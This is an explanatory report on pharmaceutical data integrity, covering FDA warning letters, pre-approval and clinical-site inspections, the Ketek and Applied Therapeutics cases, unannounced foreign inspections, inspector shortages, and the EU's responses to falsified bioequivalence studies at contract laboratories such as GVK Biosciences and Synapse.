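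Analysts can also rig the check. FDA's *Warning Letter Failure to Maintain Complete Data* describes a laboratory that required six injections of the standard but made seven on January 5, 2016. The audit trail showed that someone had permanently deleted the last one. An analyst told the investigator that staff routinely made extra injections and deleted any they did not like. These deletions made the instrument look more reliable than it was, so the drug results looked more reliable too.

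McDowall describes some subtler methods. An analyst can abort a run after one or two injections, having already seen the results, or blame an instrument failure and start again. The FDA therefore expects laboratories to record aborted injections in the audit trail and investigate them. An analyst can also redraw the standard's peaks until the standard fails, because the FDA lets laboratories discard the whole run when it does.

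### The AVA warning letter of 2026

On April 14, 2026, FDA (2026) warned AVA Inc. that its laboratory records were incomplete. The company had an instrument that identifies substances by how they absorb infrared light. The instrument's audit trail showed no activity from September 23 to 30, 2025, but the daily usage log and testing records showed drug tests on it during that period. An analyst said the system frequently crashed.

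If the tests took place and a crash destroyed the data, the records were not enduring or complete. If nobody did the tests, the log entries were not accurate. In either case, the log did not match the audit trail, and the original data were missing. The FDA could find a violation without proving which explanation was right, because the law required complete data from every test.

Investigators also found chromatograms that an analyst said came from "trial injections." If the analyst injected a real sample, leaving out the result made the test record incomplete, even if the injection was called a trial.

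The FDA found similar problems elsewhere in 2026. At a contract laboratory in India, an investigator found torn chromatography results in two garbage bags, while the official records of a study contained only handwritten values that nobody could check against the discarded originals, according to ECA Academy's *FDA Warning Letter* (2026). RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers over contamination controls, inadequate investigations* (2026) reports that a California company, Spa De Soleil, kept testing to obtain passing results. These letters show that the practices persist, but not how common they are, because the FDA sends them only to companies where it has found serious violations.

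### Recent and unfinished rules

The FDA published draft guidance on bioequivalence data in April 2024, and it was still a draft when Ren cited it two years later. According to FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity*, the agency issued its version of ICH E6(R3), the revised international standard for good clinical practice, in September 2025. The revision added a section on data governance, which covers how sponsors and clinical investigators should manage trial data and the computer systems that hold them.

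The European Union is rewriting two parts of its manufacturing guide, Chapter 4 on documentation and Annex 11 on computerized systems. The draft of Chapter 4 defines ten attributes under the name ALCOA++, one more than ALCOA+. Regulators had yet to work through the comments on the draft, so Investigations of a Dog, a blog by a quality specialist, was premature in welcoming it as the end of three decades of arguments over definitions.

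By April 2026, the review of comments on Chapter 4 was finished, but about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 still needed detailed examination, according to Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of sending both final texts to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. The EU has already gone further for veterinary medicines, making its rules on computerized systems and data integrity directly binding law on July 16, 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* (2026).

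A new Annex 22 would cover artificial intelligence in drug manufacturing. The 2025 draft ruled out generative AI, including large language models, for tasks that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Many commenters wanted the rules to depend on the risk of each use instead. The EMA began a workshop on the question on June 30, 2026, and was still considering its position, according to its *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* (2026). In minutes from June 2026, EMA (2026) expected publication in early 2027. Annex 22 was still a draft on November 4, as Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* noted.

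### False data in good records

A record can have nearly all the ALCOA+ attributes and still be false. If a technician puts the brand drug in a vial labeled as the generic, the chromatograph will measure the contents correctly. The software will store the analyst's name, the right time and the complete raw file, and the audit trail will show no changes. Only accuracy is missing, and a reviewer cannot see that from the file. Electronic controls cover what happens after data enter the computer, so they give much less protection against a switched tube, an invented volunteer or a false label.

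Defenders can reply that the rules make fraud harder to hide, even when they do not prevent it. A forger has to make separate records agree, as in the Par and Halsey cases, and inspectors look for contradictions such as the one between AVA's log and its audit trail. This reply is convincing when someone falsifies records after the fact, but weaker when someone prepares a false sample before the first entry.

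Another objection is that record-keeping can replace thought. At a 1999 workshop on clinical trials, a speaker estimated that each trial had about 10 million opportunities for error, because staff handled each piece of data at least six times. Even one mistake per 1,000 opportunities would produce 10,000 errors. The National Academies' *Final Comments* recommends collecting only data directly related to the outcome under study, because unnecessary data bring more errors and can make important results harder to interpret.

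Reviewers who check one record at a time can also miss a problem that is obvious across many. Pharmaceutical Online describes a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Quality staff approved every rating, and each seemed reasonable. When the company compared several months of results, it noticed that no problem at one site had received a high rating. The tool had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, and it underrated problems at a site that only packaged products.

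In an extreme case, a company can produce the required documents without understanding them. One manufacturer told FDA inspectors that it had used AI to write its product specifications, procedures and production records in order to comply with the agency's requirements. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports that the FDA responded in April 2026 that someone authorized by the quality unit must review anything the AI produces. The agency had not explained how much review would be enough, a question raised in the article.

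Regulators have tried to discourage paperwork for its own sake. Woodcock (1999), summarizing that year's workshop in *Summary of Issues*, rejected the "myth" that the FDA could not accept errors in an application. The 2018 guidance lets companies concentrate on the data that matter most to patients and products. But an inspector can cite a missing signature more easily than poor judgment, so companies still have a reason to prioritize signatures.

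McDowall concludes that laboratories have learned "very little" in the 20 years since Able, though he says many companies, particularly larger ones, have closed the gaps in their systems. He thinks falsification continues in subtler forms at unethical companies, and he holds senior managers mainly responsible. At Able, managers had told staff that every batch would pass or they would lose their jobs. The FDA added advice on management's role to its 2018 guidance, asking executives to build a culture in which employees report problems promptly. It also requires companies to formally investigate any suspected falsification, however they learn of it, but the people in charge may be the ones who wanted the batch to pass.

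## Inspections before approval and at clinical trial sites

The FDA can catch most false figures in a drug application only by comparing them with records kept elsewhere. It does this mainly through two inspection programs. Pre-approval inspections cover the factories and laboratories that make and test the drug. Bioresearch monitoring (BIMO) covers the studies that support the application, including the doctors who treat the volunteers.

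Before the 1989 scandal, the FDA largely trusted companies to send accurate data. David Kessler, who became commissioner in 1990, said he had learned from the scandal that the agency must audit the data it acts on, and that "the honor system is out the window." The agency set up pre-approval inspections in response to the scandal. A 1993 rule required applicants to supply an extra copy of the manufacturing section of each application, which inspectors could compare with what they found at the plant.

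### How the FDA decides which plants to visit

The FDA does not visit every plant named in an application. Its revised instructions to staff, FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), took effect on August 10, 2026. A team of reviewers and inspection staff considers each site's inspection history, recalls and complaints, and how hard the drug is to make. A plant that has made similar tablets for years without trouble may not need a visit, while one new to sterile injections probably does. Doubts about the accuracy of the data can also trigger an inspection.

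The FDA's drug center normally has 60 days after receiving an application to request an inspection. Instead of visiting a site, it can use reports from trusted foreign regulators, demand records from the company or evaluate the site remotely. The FDA can therefore approve a drug without sending an inspector to the plant to check the application.

Each inspection can have up to four objectives.

| Objective | What inspectors check | When they check it |
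|---|---|---|
| Readiness for commercial manufacturing | Whether the site can make the drug reliably at full scale | Every inspection, though some parts depend on risk |
| Conformance to the application | Whether the recipe, equipment, test methods and batch records match the application | Every inspection |
| Data integrity audit | Whether raw data support the reported figures | Every inspection, in more depth if problems appear |
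| Commitment to quality in development | Whether managers support and oversee sound development work | First inspection, then periodically and after major changes |

The FDA revised its pre-approval inspection program after the fraud at Able Laboratories, which had passed seven such inspections (McDowall, *Do You Understand FDA's Updated Approach to Pre-Approval Inspections*). The revised program took effect in 2012, after the agency trained its inspectors (Spectroscopy, 2023).

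### Tracing figures to raw records

Inspectors cannot check every figure in an application, so they choose important data sets or pick some at random. Stability, dissolution and impurity results are common choices. A figure has what the FDA calls factual integrity if it matches an original record, for example if the peak on a stored chromatogram works out to the 98.6% reported in the application. It has contextual integrity if the surrounding records also support it. For example, the full sequence of injections from that day should contain no unexplained failures, and the stockroom should have held enough ingredients to make the batch.

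Suppose an application describes three batches of 100,000 tablets, each tablet containing 50 mg of active ingredient. The batches need 15 kg of the ingredient in total, but the plant's records show one delivery of 12 kg, and 1 kg is still in the stockroom. The other 11 kg would make at most 220,000 tablets. Either the company made less than it reported, or it used ingredient from an undisclosed supplier. Every test result could still match its chromatogram, because the laboratory may have tested tablets the company did make. Par's raw material records revealed its false batch size in the same way.

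Inspectors also check physical evidence against records. If the tablets kept from a bioequivalence study differ in color, shape or embossing from those the study's records describe, the company may have tested something else. Other warning signs include backdated stability tests, batches left out of the stability program and stray references to a failed study. If a plant seems incapable of doing the work, inspectors should consider whether the company is secretly using another site, which FDA calls a "shadow factory."

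The lead inspector reports concerns within two business days of closing the inspection. The field office then recommends approving the application or withholding approval, and the drug center makes the final recommendation. If inspectors find a pattern of unreliable data, they should consider extending the inspection to drugs already on sale. If those drugs have the same problem, the field office should consider recommending the AIP or a for-cause inspection.

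### Checking trial data against patients' records

The FDA classified 1,076 bioresearch monitoring inspections in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*. Of these, 609 covered clinical investigators, the doctors who run a trial at a hospital or clinic. Another 137 covered bioequivalence studies, 99 covered sponsors and contract research organizations (CROs), and 86 covered the committees that review research on people. Most of the rest covered laboratory safety studies and companies' reporting of side effects.

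The FDA usually finds sites to inspect through marketing applications and ranks them by risk, according to *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. For a brand-name drug, reviewers aim to meet within 45 days of receiving the application to discuss their plans, including which sites to inspect. A clinic that enrolled many patients deserves attention because false data from it can shift the trial's overall result. Complaints, past violations and implausibly good results are other reasons to inspect a site, and statistical screening can help find suspicious ones.

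At a trial site, inspectors compare the data the sponsor submitted with the patients' records. If the submission lists normal liver tests for patient 9 on March 3, they look for the laboratory's report and a note of the visit in the hospital chart. They also look in the chart for events missing from the submission. If an emergency admission is missing, the investigator may have left out a side effect.

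The drug accounts provide a separate check on patient charts. If a clinic received 40 bottles, recorded giving 34 to patients and sent two back, four should remain. If inspectors count ten, six of the bottles recorded as given probably never reached patients. Consent forms can reveal invented patients as well as a failure to protect real ones. Each patient should sign before the first study procedure, so a form dated on a day when the clinic was closed raises doubts about the whole visit.

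The most common findings at clinical investigators' sites include departures from the study plan, poor case histories, poor drug accounting, unreported side effects and problems with consent. Many of these could result from carelessness, but inspectors need accurate case histories and drug records to detect fraud, so poor record-keeping can also make fraud harder to prove.

### The Ketek safety study

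Ketek was an antibiotic made by Aventis, which later became part of Sanofi-Aventis. The FDA worried that Ketek might damage the liver, so in 2001 it asked for a large safety study. More than 1,800 doctors enrolled about 24,000 patients in Study 3014, which compared Ketek with another antibiotic.

Dr. Anne Kirkman Campbell of Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled the most patients, more than 400, and the company paid $400 for each. Ann Marie Cisneros, who had visited the clinic for the CRO managing the study, told a House subcommittee in 2008 that Campbell had enrolled about 1% of the town's adults, that no patient had dropped out, and that the consent forms had suspicious signatures and dates. FDA inspectors visited in October 2002 and found serious problems. Campbell later pleaded guilty to fraud and received a 57-month prison sentence.

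Cisneros said the CRO had told Aventis about her concerns before the company submitted the study. Aventis said it had investigated and had not knowingly submitted false data. Both accounts can be true if the company saw the warning signs and wrongly dismissed them. In a 2007 warning letter, the FDA faulted the company for failing to monitor the study properly.

In January 2003 the FDA presented the study to an outside advisory committee without saying that inspectors had found serious problems. The committee recommended approval. Officials later said they had kept quiet because of the criminal investigation. David Ross, a former FDA reviewer of the drug, criticized this silence in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. The investigation might justify withholding a suspect's name, but it does not justify letting advisers rely on a study that the agency itself doubted.

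Campbell's patients made up less than 2% of the study, so removing them would have barely changed the totals. But inspectors also found serious violations at other clinics with high enrollment, which cast doubt on the whole study. The FDA approved Ketek in April 2004 and said it had relied on other trials and on reports from countries where the drug was already sold. Ross objected that such reports could not replace a sound safety study, because doctors report only some of the side effects they see. After reports of severe liver injury, the FDA withdrew two of Ketek's three approved uses in February 2007.

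Inspecting the clinic with the most patients first was a good way to choose a site, and the inspection found the fraud. The failure came afterward, when the finding did not reach the people advising on approval.

### Applied Therapeutics' deleted data

Applied Therapeutics wanted to sell govorestat for classic galactosemia, a rare disease that interferes with how the body handles carbohydrates. It tested the drug in 47 children. Clinics recorded some of the children's assessments in Q-global, Pearson's online system, according to The FDA Group's *Inside the FDA Warning Letter*.

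On March 25, 2024, the FDA told one of the clinics that inspectors were coming. Two days later, a vendor working for Applied deleted the Q-global data for all 47 children across the clinics, along with the audit trails. The inspectors' Form 483 mentioned only 11 children at one site. According to FDA's *Applied Therapeutics, Inc* (2024), Applied replied on May 9 that it could not recover those children's electronic data, which staff had entered directly into Q-global. The company said it had asked for a block on further deletions and obtained a copy of the remaining data.

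In a November 27 warning letter, the FDA extended the finding to all 47 children. The timing looks bad but does not prove that anyone meant to hide something. Either way, the FDA no longer had the original data it needed to verify the results. A backup outside the vendor's control would have prevented the loss.

The letter also cited a dosing error that was not on the Form 483. Some children had at first received too little of the drug. Applied told the clinics about this on June 17, 2021, and sent a corrected formulation 12 days later, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lawsuit accuses Applied Therapeutics of misleading investors before FDA rejection*. The FDA objected that the company had not explained the nature and extent of the errors, according to Cooley's *Beware of BIMO* (2025). Reviewers cannot properly judge whether a drug works or is safe without knowing how much of it the children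 took.

The FDA declined to approve the govorestat application in its current form, citing deficiencies. Applied's shares fell by more than 80%, according to a shareholder complaint published by Kaplan Fox (2024), and its chief executive stepped down soon after the warning letter. The complaint alleges that the company misled investors, which the inspection findings alone do not prove.

### How often inspectors find serious problems

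Few inspections of clinical investigators end in the worst classification, official action indicated (OAI). The table gives FDA's figures for all the product types it regulates.

| Fiscal year | Inspections | Voluntary action indicated | Official action indicated | OAI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 544 | 110 | 5 | 0.9% |
| 2021 | 437 | 82 | 5 | 1.1% |
| 2022 | 504 | 87 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 681 | 136 | 9 | 1.3% |
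| 2024 | 609 | 110 | 15 | 2.5% |

GAO put the share of drug trials and related studies with serious deficiencies at 3% for 2012 to 2020. This rate does not measure how common fraud is. The FDA inspects sites it considers risky, which should push the rate up, but inspectors can miss fraud, and some serious problems get a milder classification.

The GAO interviewed 15 of the roughly 100 BIMO investigators, and some were frustrated that the problems they found did not lead to more serious classifications. Citeline's *US FDA's Bioresearch Monitoring Program Should Evaluate Hiring And Retention Strategies* reports that the drug center was overriding their recommendations. Improved compliance could also explain the mild results. FDA officials told the GAO that changes around 2017 in how companies monitored trials could have improved compliance, according to CenterWatch's *Retention of BIMO Investigators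 a Major Inspection Issue for FDA*.

Bioequivalence studies show why a mild inspection classification is weak evidence of sound data. In 2024, inspectors found objectionable conditions in 64 of 137 inspections of these studies, but only one was classified as Official Action Indicated (OAI). The GAO found that the rules for these studies lacked basic requirements, such as keeping records and following the study plan, which limited the violations the FDA could cite. The FDA had begun revising them.

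The FDA can also reject data from a site it has not classified as Official Action Indicated (OAI), according to its *Notification of Interested Parties* (2025), a procedure for animal drugs. One uncorrectable error might ruin a study at an otherwise well-run site. A site that fixes its procedures can earn a better classification, but its old data may still be unusable.

Doctors may not learn of serious violations that the FDA finds in clinical trials. In a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, the journalist Charles Seife identified 57 published trials in which inspectors had found significant violations at one or more sites. The violations included false information in 22 of the trials. Only three of the 78 journal articles that resulted from the 57 trials mentioned the problems. Seife had to match heavily redacted FDA documents to published trials, so his sample cannot be used to estimate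 how often this happens overall. Violations at one site may not change a large trial's conclusion, but readers cannot judge that without knowing about them.

Inspectors see only a small part of the research. In 2007, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of clinical trial sites over several years. Suppose five of a trial's 100 clinics are falsifying data, and inspectors pick four clinics at random. The chance that they miss all five dishonest clinics is

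(95 × 94 × 93 × 92) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) = 81%

Choosing which clinics to inspect by risk can considerably improve the odds of finding a dishonest one, as it did with Ketek, but only if dishonest clinics stand out. A careful forger with average enrollment and results would be much harder to find.

### Announced and unannounced visits

Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) reports that foreign plants, like Ranbaxy's in 2006, have received up to 12 weeks' notice of inspections, while the FDA has often visited American plants without warning. The difference matters because, according to figures cited by GAO, 52% of the plants making finished drugs for the US market and 73% of those making active ingredients were abroad in March 2021.

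The FDA ran a pilot of short-notice and unannounced inspections in India from 2014 until July 2015. Katherine Eban reported in her 2019 book *Bottle of Lies* that the share of inspections classified as Official Action Indicated (OAI) rose by almost 60%. This fits the view that advance notice helps companies hide problems. But the FDA did not randomly assign plants to surprise visits, so differences between plants or inspectors could explain part of the increase.

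Congress later told the FDA to try again, and a new pilot began in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024, the FDA had made 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). These counts do not show whether unannounced inspections found more problems. The GAO had urged the FDA to design the pilot using sound evaluation practices, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Official Highlights Foreign Drug Manufacturing Oversight Challenges Faced by FDA* (2024). A useful comparison would need similar plants in the announced and unannounced groups.

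On May 6, 2025, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections to other countries. Commissioner Martin Makary called advance notice for foreign companies a double standard. RAPS's *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections* reported that the agency gave few details about how it would carry out the expansion. In its announcement, the FDA also said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign companies had advance notice. This comparison can't show how much notice matters, because the plants the FDA inspects abroad may be riskier to begin with.

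Advance notice is still normal for clinical trial inspections. According to *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (December 2025), the FDA generally announces bioresearch monitoring (BIMO) inspections both in the United States and abroad. Foreign sites usually get earlier notice because inspectors need permission to enter the country. The FDA can skip the announcement if a warning might affect the inspection.

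Regulators have sensible reasons to give notice of inspections. A doctor may be away or treating patients when inspectors arrive, and staff may need time to arrange access to electronic records. At a factory, inspectors may want to watch the company make the drug. For an original new drug application, the FDA aims to give at least 60 days' notice if it needs to see production, though it reserves the right to inspect at any time.

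Advance notice is much harder to justify for a records audit, since the company can use the time to create or destroy evidence. The FDA could reduce this risk by requesting copies of key files before announcing a visit, or by arriving early to examine records and returning to watch production. Neither approach would expose every fraud, because a company that carefully falsified its records when it made them may need little time to prepare.

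### Too few inspectors

The FDA also needs enough investigators to make surprise visits. GAO found that clinical research inspections peaked in 2017 and then declined, which FDA officials blamed on the pandemic and a shortage of investigators. From 2018 to July 2023, the FDA missed the requested deadline for about 30% of one common type of inspection. Because of vacancies, it also never completed 6% of clinical research inspections in that period, according to RAPS's *GAO report recommends FDA evaluate how it recruits*.

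The FDA had similar trouble inspecting factories. Vacancies among drug investigators rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024, according to Fierce Pharma's *GAO takes FDA to task over lagging plant inspections, recommends action plan*. The agency hired 105 inspectors between 2022 and 2024 but lost about as many, according to MPR News' *FDA layoffs could compromise safety of medications made at foreign factories* (2025). That left about 230, a third of whom lacked the experience to inspect foreign plants on their own.

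Hiring does not solve this quickly because a new inspector may need two to three years of training. In March 2025 the government proposed cutting about 3,500 FDA jobs, and the effect on inspections was not yet clear when the GAO published *Overseeing Food and Drug Safety*. Unnamed FDA officials said staff cuts had already made it harder for inspection teams to keep up, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). Even so, the number of BIMO inspections stayed above 1,000 in fiscal 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*.

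Remote assessments let the FDA check more sites with fewer trips. Staff examine records from a distance and may question employees by video. The agency relied on them heavily during the pandemic, when on-site bioequivalence inspections fell from 208 in fiscal 2020 to 25 in 2021. It completed 77 remote assessments of bioequivalence studies in 2021 and still did 48 in 2024.

FDA does not consider a remote assessment equivalent to an inspection. Of the 69 BIMO assessments it classified in 2024, 23 identified problems, but none received the equivalent of an OAI classification. On-site bioequivalence inspections rarely received one either, so these results do not establish that remote assessments miss more. Remote assessments call for caution mainly because the reviewer mostly sees what the site provides. A site could easily have left the notebook of matching blood curves that Ren described, or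 the torn results in an Indian laboratory's garbage bags, out of the files it was asked for.

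## Falsified bioequivalence studies at contract research organizations

Many generic drug companies pay a contract research organization (CRO) to run their bioequivalence studies. The CRO may give volunteers the tablets, measure the drug in their blood, or both. A CRO often works for many applicants, so fraud at one laboratory can put hundreds of drugs in doubt. Between 2011 and 2024, American and European regulators rejected studies from six CROs.

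### Why one laboratory's fraud spreads

Several companies often sell the same generic under different names, relying on one bioequivalence study. Synapse Labs, a CRO in Pune, India, tested a version of the diabetes drug sitagliptin that 18 license holders sold, most of them in the Sandoz group, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2024). When regulators stopped trusting Synapse, all 18 license holders needed new evidence.

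An applicant can visit the clinic and check its own study, but it does not see the CRO's work for other customers. If a laboratory copies a volunteer's blood concentration curve from one customer's study into another's, each customer sees a curve that looks normal.

Applicants also have little reason to check more closely. A failed study can set a company back months and let competitors overtake it, so a CRO whose studies usually pass is attractive, especially if it is cheap. An honest laboratory that reports a failure may lose the customer to a less careful one. In 1982, PharmaKinetics caught its customer Bolar attempting a substitution and gave it another chance. In the later cases, suspicion fell on the CRO's own staff, and a customer could benefit from their work without knowing how they had done it.

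### Six laboratories compared

| Laboratory | What regulators found | Who found it | Delay | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cetero, Houston (2011) | False dates and times for laboratory work | An employee, then FDA inspectors | False records from 2005, FDA notice in 2011 | Applicants had to repeat studies or retest samples |
| GVK Biosciences, Hyderabad (2014) | Falsified heart tracings | French inspectors | False records from 2008, EU decision in 2015 | EU suspended about 700 forms and strengths |
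| Semler, Bangalore (2016) | Substituted and manipulated samples | FDA inspectors | Three months from FDA notice to EMA recommendation | EMA recommended suspending close to 300 products |
| Panexcell, Mumbai (2021) | Nearly identical blood curves | Austrian and German inspectors | Almost 14 months from EMA recommendation to FDA notice | EU suspensions, then FDA rejection of all studies |
| Synchron, Ahmedabad (2021) | Overlapping blood curves and odd groups of results | FDA inspectors and reviewers | First EU findings in 2005, FDA rejection of all studies in 2021 | EMA recommended suspending about 100 generics |
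| Synapse, Pune (2023–24) | Overlapping blood curves in over 20 studies | Spanish inspectors working remotely | Three and a half years from first inspection to EU decision | EU suspended most of the medicines it reviewed |

Cetero's staff recorded laboratory work as done by people who were not in the building at the time, much as Ranbaxy's employees signed for days when they were absent. The FDA doubted five years of studies from Cetero's Houston laboratory. The false times did not alter the stored blood samples, so the agency let some applicants have them analyzed again elsewhere.

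At Semler, the samples themselves were suspect, so retesting them would not have helped. An FDA inspection found that someone had substituted and manipulated volunteers' samples, and the World Health Organization also raised serious concerns, according to CenterWatch's *EMA suspends Semler's medicines over flawed studies*. Sellers of the affected drugs included Sandoz, Teva, Mylan and Sanofi, according to Citeline's *Semler Dirty Data*. Large companies with their own quality departments had evidently not detected the problem either.

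Inspectors who examined one Panexcell study in October 2019 found that several volunteers' drug concentration curves were "exceptionally similar," according to the European Medicines Agency's *CHMP List of questions* (2020). People absorb and clear drugs at different speeds, so near-identical curves suggest that someone measured one person's blood and reported it as several people's.

Regulators could have stopped Synchron much earlier. EU inspectors had similar concerns about it in 2005 and 2009, but regulators treated each as an isolated problem and rejected only the studies concerned, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2022). The FDA inspected the site in November 2019. It also analyzed data from many studies and found overlapping curves and groups of volunteers in which the generic-to-brand ratio was mostly above 1 or mostly below 1. Ren's two groups had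 a more extreme form of this pattern. In 2021 the FDA concluded that Synchron was "responsible for the creation of false data."

Five EU countries then asked for a review, and in May 2022 the EMA moved to suspend around 100 generics, according to Taylor (2022) in *Euro Roundup*. This was 17 years after the first EU finding. The second finding, in 2009, was a good reason to check more of the studies, though one bad study in 2005 may not have justified rejecting the rest.

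### The false heart tracings at GVK

GVK Biosciences ran a clinic in Hyderabad where volunteers took trial drugs and gave blood. Inspectors from the French medicines agency, ANSM, visited from May 19 to 23, 2014, according to GMP Compliance's *Data Integrity*. They found falsified electrocardiograms in all nine trials they examined.

Staff at GVK Biosciences submitted one person's ECG for several volunteers, according to FDAnews' *700 Drugs Face Suspension in EU Over GVK Biosciences Flap*. The copied recordings came from the check-out examination at the end of a volunteer's stay. At least ten people falsified ECGs from at least July 2008 to 2013, according to a letter from Sabine Jülicher to the EMA's human medicines committee, quoted in Outsourcing-Pharma's *EMA opens investigation into India's GVK Bio over ECG falsifications* (2014). Jülicher blamed poor training and investigators who did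 not properly oversee the trials.

The inspectors examined only a small part of the clinic's work, but all nine trials they checked contained false ECGs, which is strong evidence that the practice was common. If 70% of the clinic's trials had contained false ECGs, the chance of finding them in all nine trials picked at random would have been only about 4% (0.7⁹). The true share was therefore probably above 70%, provided the inspectors had not chosen trials they already suspected. This estimate covers only false ECGs, not false blood levels.

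On September 25, 2014, the EMA's committee began a referral, an EU-wide review of medicines that member states have authorized. In a referral the committee recommends whether to keep, change, suspend or withdraw each authorization, and the European Commission then issues a decision that binds every member state.

Some countries acted before the committee finished, so national responses to the same inspection differed for several months. In December, France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg suspended 25 generics, according to GaBI Online's *EU Member States suspend generics approvals due to problems at CRO* (2014). The British regulator was unlikely to follow and said it had no evidence that medicines on the UK market were unsafe, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg suspend drug licences for some GVK Biosciences* (2014).

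By January 2015 the committee had reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines tested at Hyderabad, according to the European Medicines Agency's *GVK Biosciences*. It counted 5 mg and 10 mg tablets of the same drug separately, so the number of different drugs was much smaller. Companies had enough data from other sources for more than 300. The committee recommended suspending the other 700 or so, unless a country considered them critical for patients.

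Companies selling seven of the medicines asked the committee to reconsider. On May 21 it removed the blood pressure drug Bivolet from the list and kept the rest on it. The Commission issued its decision on July 16, and countries had until August 20 to comply, according to AFP's *EU suspends sale of 700 generic drugs made in India* (2015).

### Did the ECGs matter to bioequivalence?

GVK BIO argued that the ECGs had nothing to do with the results. An ECG helps show whether a volunteer is healthy but does not measure how much drug reaches the blood, so copying one changes neither Cmax nor AUC. In its response to the recommendation, GVK BIO complained that the EMA had gone from nine studies to every study at the clinic on the basis of a "doubt," and called this "highly disproportional."

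ANSM, the French inspectors' own agency, agreed with GVK BIO that the ECGs were not essential for showing bioequivalence. According to GVK BIO, ANSM also said that the findings should not be extended to the company's blood analysis and statistics, or to its other site in Ahmedabad.

The Indian government also objected. P. V. Appaji, who led Pharmexcil, an export council set up by India's commerce ministry, said ANSM had given no scientific evidence of manipulation. He told Outsourcing-Pharma that British inspectors had audited GVK BIO at the same time without reporting the ECGs (*'Unjustified' ban of GVK-tested drugs has damaged India, says Pharmexcil*). He added that 37 audits and inspections had found no systemic problem, and that an FDA doctor and teams from three countries had reviewed the data without finding fault.

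The EMA's case depended on who had falsified the ECGs and for how long. According to GVK BIO's statement in domain-b's *EU regulators disapprove GVK Bio's clinical trials* (2014), the agency's committee accepted that the recordings might not be directly relevant to the tests, but the same employees had done other critical work in the trials. The EMA also stressed that the manipulation was systematic, had gone on for at least five years and involved many staff.

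This reasoning is convincing for the clinical half of a study. The result depends on staff giving each volunteer the right tablet and drawing blood at the recorded time, and no later measurement can fully confirm that they did. By copying ECGs, employees had shown they were willing to file results that did not come from the recorded examination.

Someone may copy a routine ECG only to save time, but swapping tablets or tubes would have been a deliberate attempt to get a drug approved. The French findings did not prove that anyone at GVK BIO had swapped either. The EMA did not need to prove it, because the applicant has to supply reliable evidence of bioequivalence.

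The 37 clean audits are weaker evidence than they seem, because an auditor would notice matching ECGs only by comparing volunteers' recordings with one another. GVK BIO's response did not deny the duplication. The British inspectors' silence is harder to dismiss, but it does not explain the matching recordings.

India threatened to involve the World Trade Organization in the dispute, then deferred free trade talks with the EU that were due to resume in August 2015 after a two-year break, according to RAPS's *India Defers Free Trade Talks in Protest Against EMA Ban*. The EMA did not change its position. An ANSM spokesperson said the findings were not a judgment on Indian trials in general, since inspectors had also found deficiencies elsewhere, including in the EU.

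Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that ANSM later lifted suspensions case by case. The agency explained that the finished products might well have been of acceptable quality, but the test conditions were not acceptable.

### How medicines tested at Synapse stayed on the market

Spanish inspectors examined Synapse Labs remotely in November 2020 and again in 2022. In more than 20 studies from 2013 to 2018, they found pairs of volunteers with overlapping blood concentration curves. Synapse also could not show that its computer systems protected the data. It acknowledged most of the findings but could not rule out that someone had deliberately misrepresented data. Spain requested a referral in June 2023, and the EMA's human medicines committee reviewed more than 400 medicines, according to GMP Compliance's *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*.

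Synapse's customers defended their studies by saying they had monitored the work on site, and that British, American and several EU authorities had inspected Synapse and found it compliant. Some suggested that the blood-level curves were similar because the volunteers were related or of the same race. The committee replied that this could not produce exactly the same blood levels over time.

Other Synapse customers had used software to look for matching curves in their own data and found them in only two studies. The committee did not accept these results either, because Synapse's quality system had failed to catch the known problems and could have missed others that left no matching curves. A clean result from such software is some evidence that a study is valid, but it cannot confirm which subjects took which tablets.

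In December 2023 the committee recommended suspending most of the medicines. A medicine could survive if its maker had adequate evidence from elsewhere, and the committee decided this product by product:

| Medicine | Evidence from outside Synapse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sitagliptin, 18 license holders | A new bioequivalence study | Kept |
| Sunitinib, four companies | A study on an empty stomach, which was sufficient without Synapse's study after food | Kept |
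| Nortriptyline | Laboratory tests, because the drug dissolves and absorbs almost completely | Kept |
| Sitagliptin with metformin, 50/1000 mg | A new bioequivalence study | Kept |
| Sitagliptin with metformin, 50/850 mg | None for this strength in time | Suspended |

Eight companies or groups of companies asked for a re-examination. On re-examination, the committee can consider only scientific data it had before its first opinion, so companies cannot submit studies they have finished since. Makers of the 50/850 mg tablet argued that it was similar enough to the stronger tablet not to need a separate study, but they had sent the supporting data too late. In March 2024 the committee changed its opinion on only one medicine, Nibufar, a version of sunitinib. Its maker had sent the same evidence as the four successful sunitinib companies, but the committee had overlooked it because of a technical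 problem.

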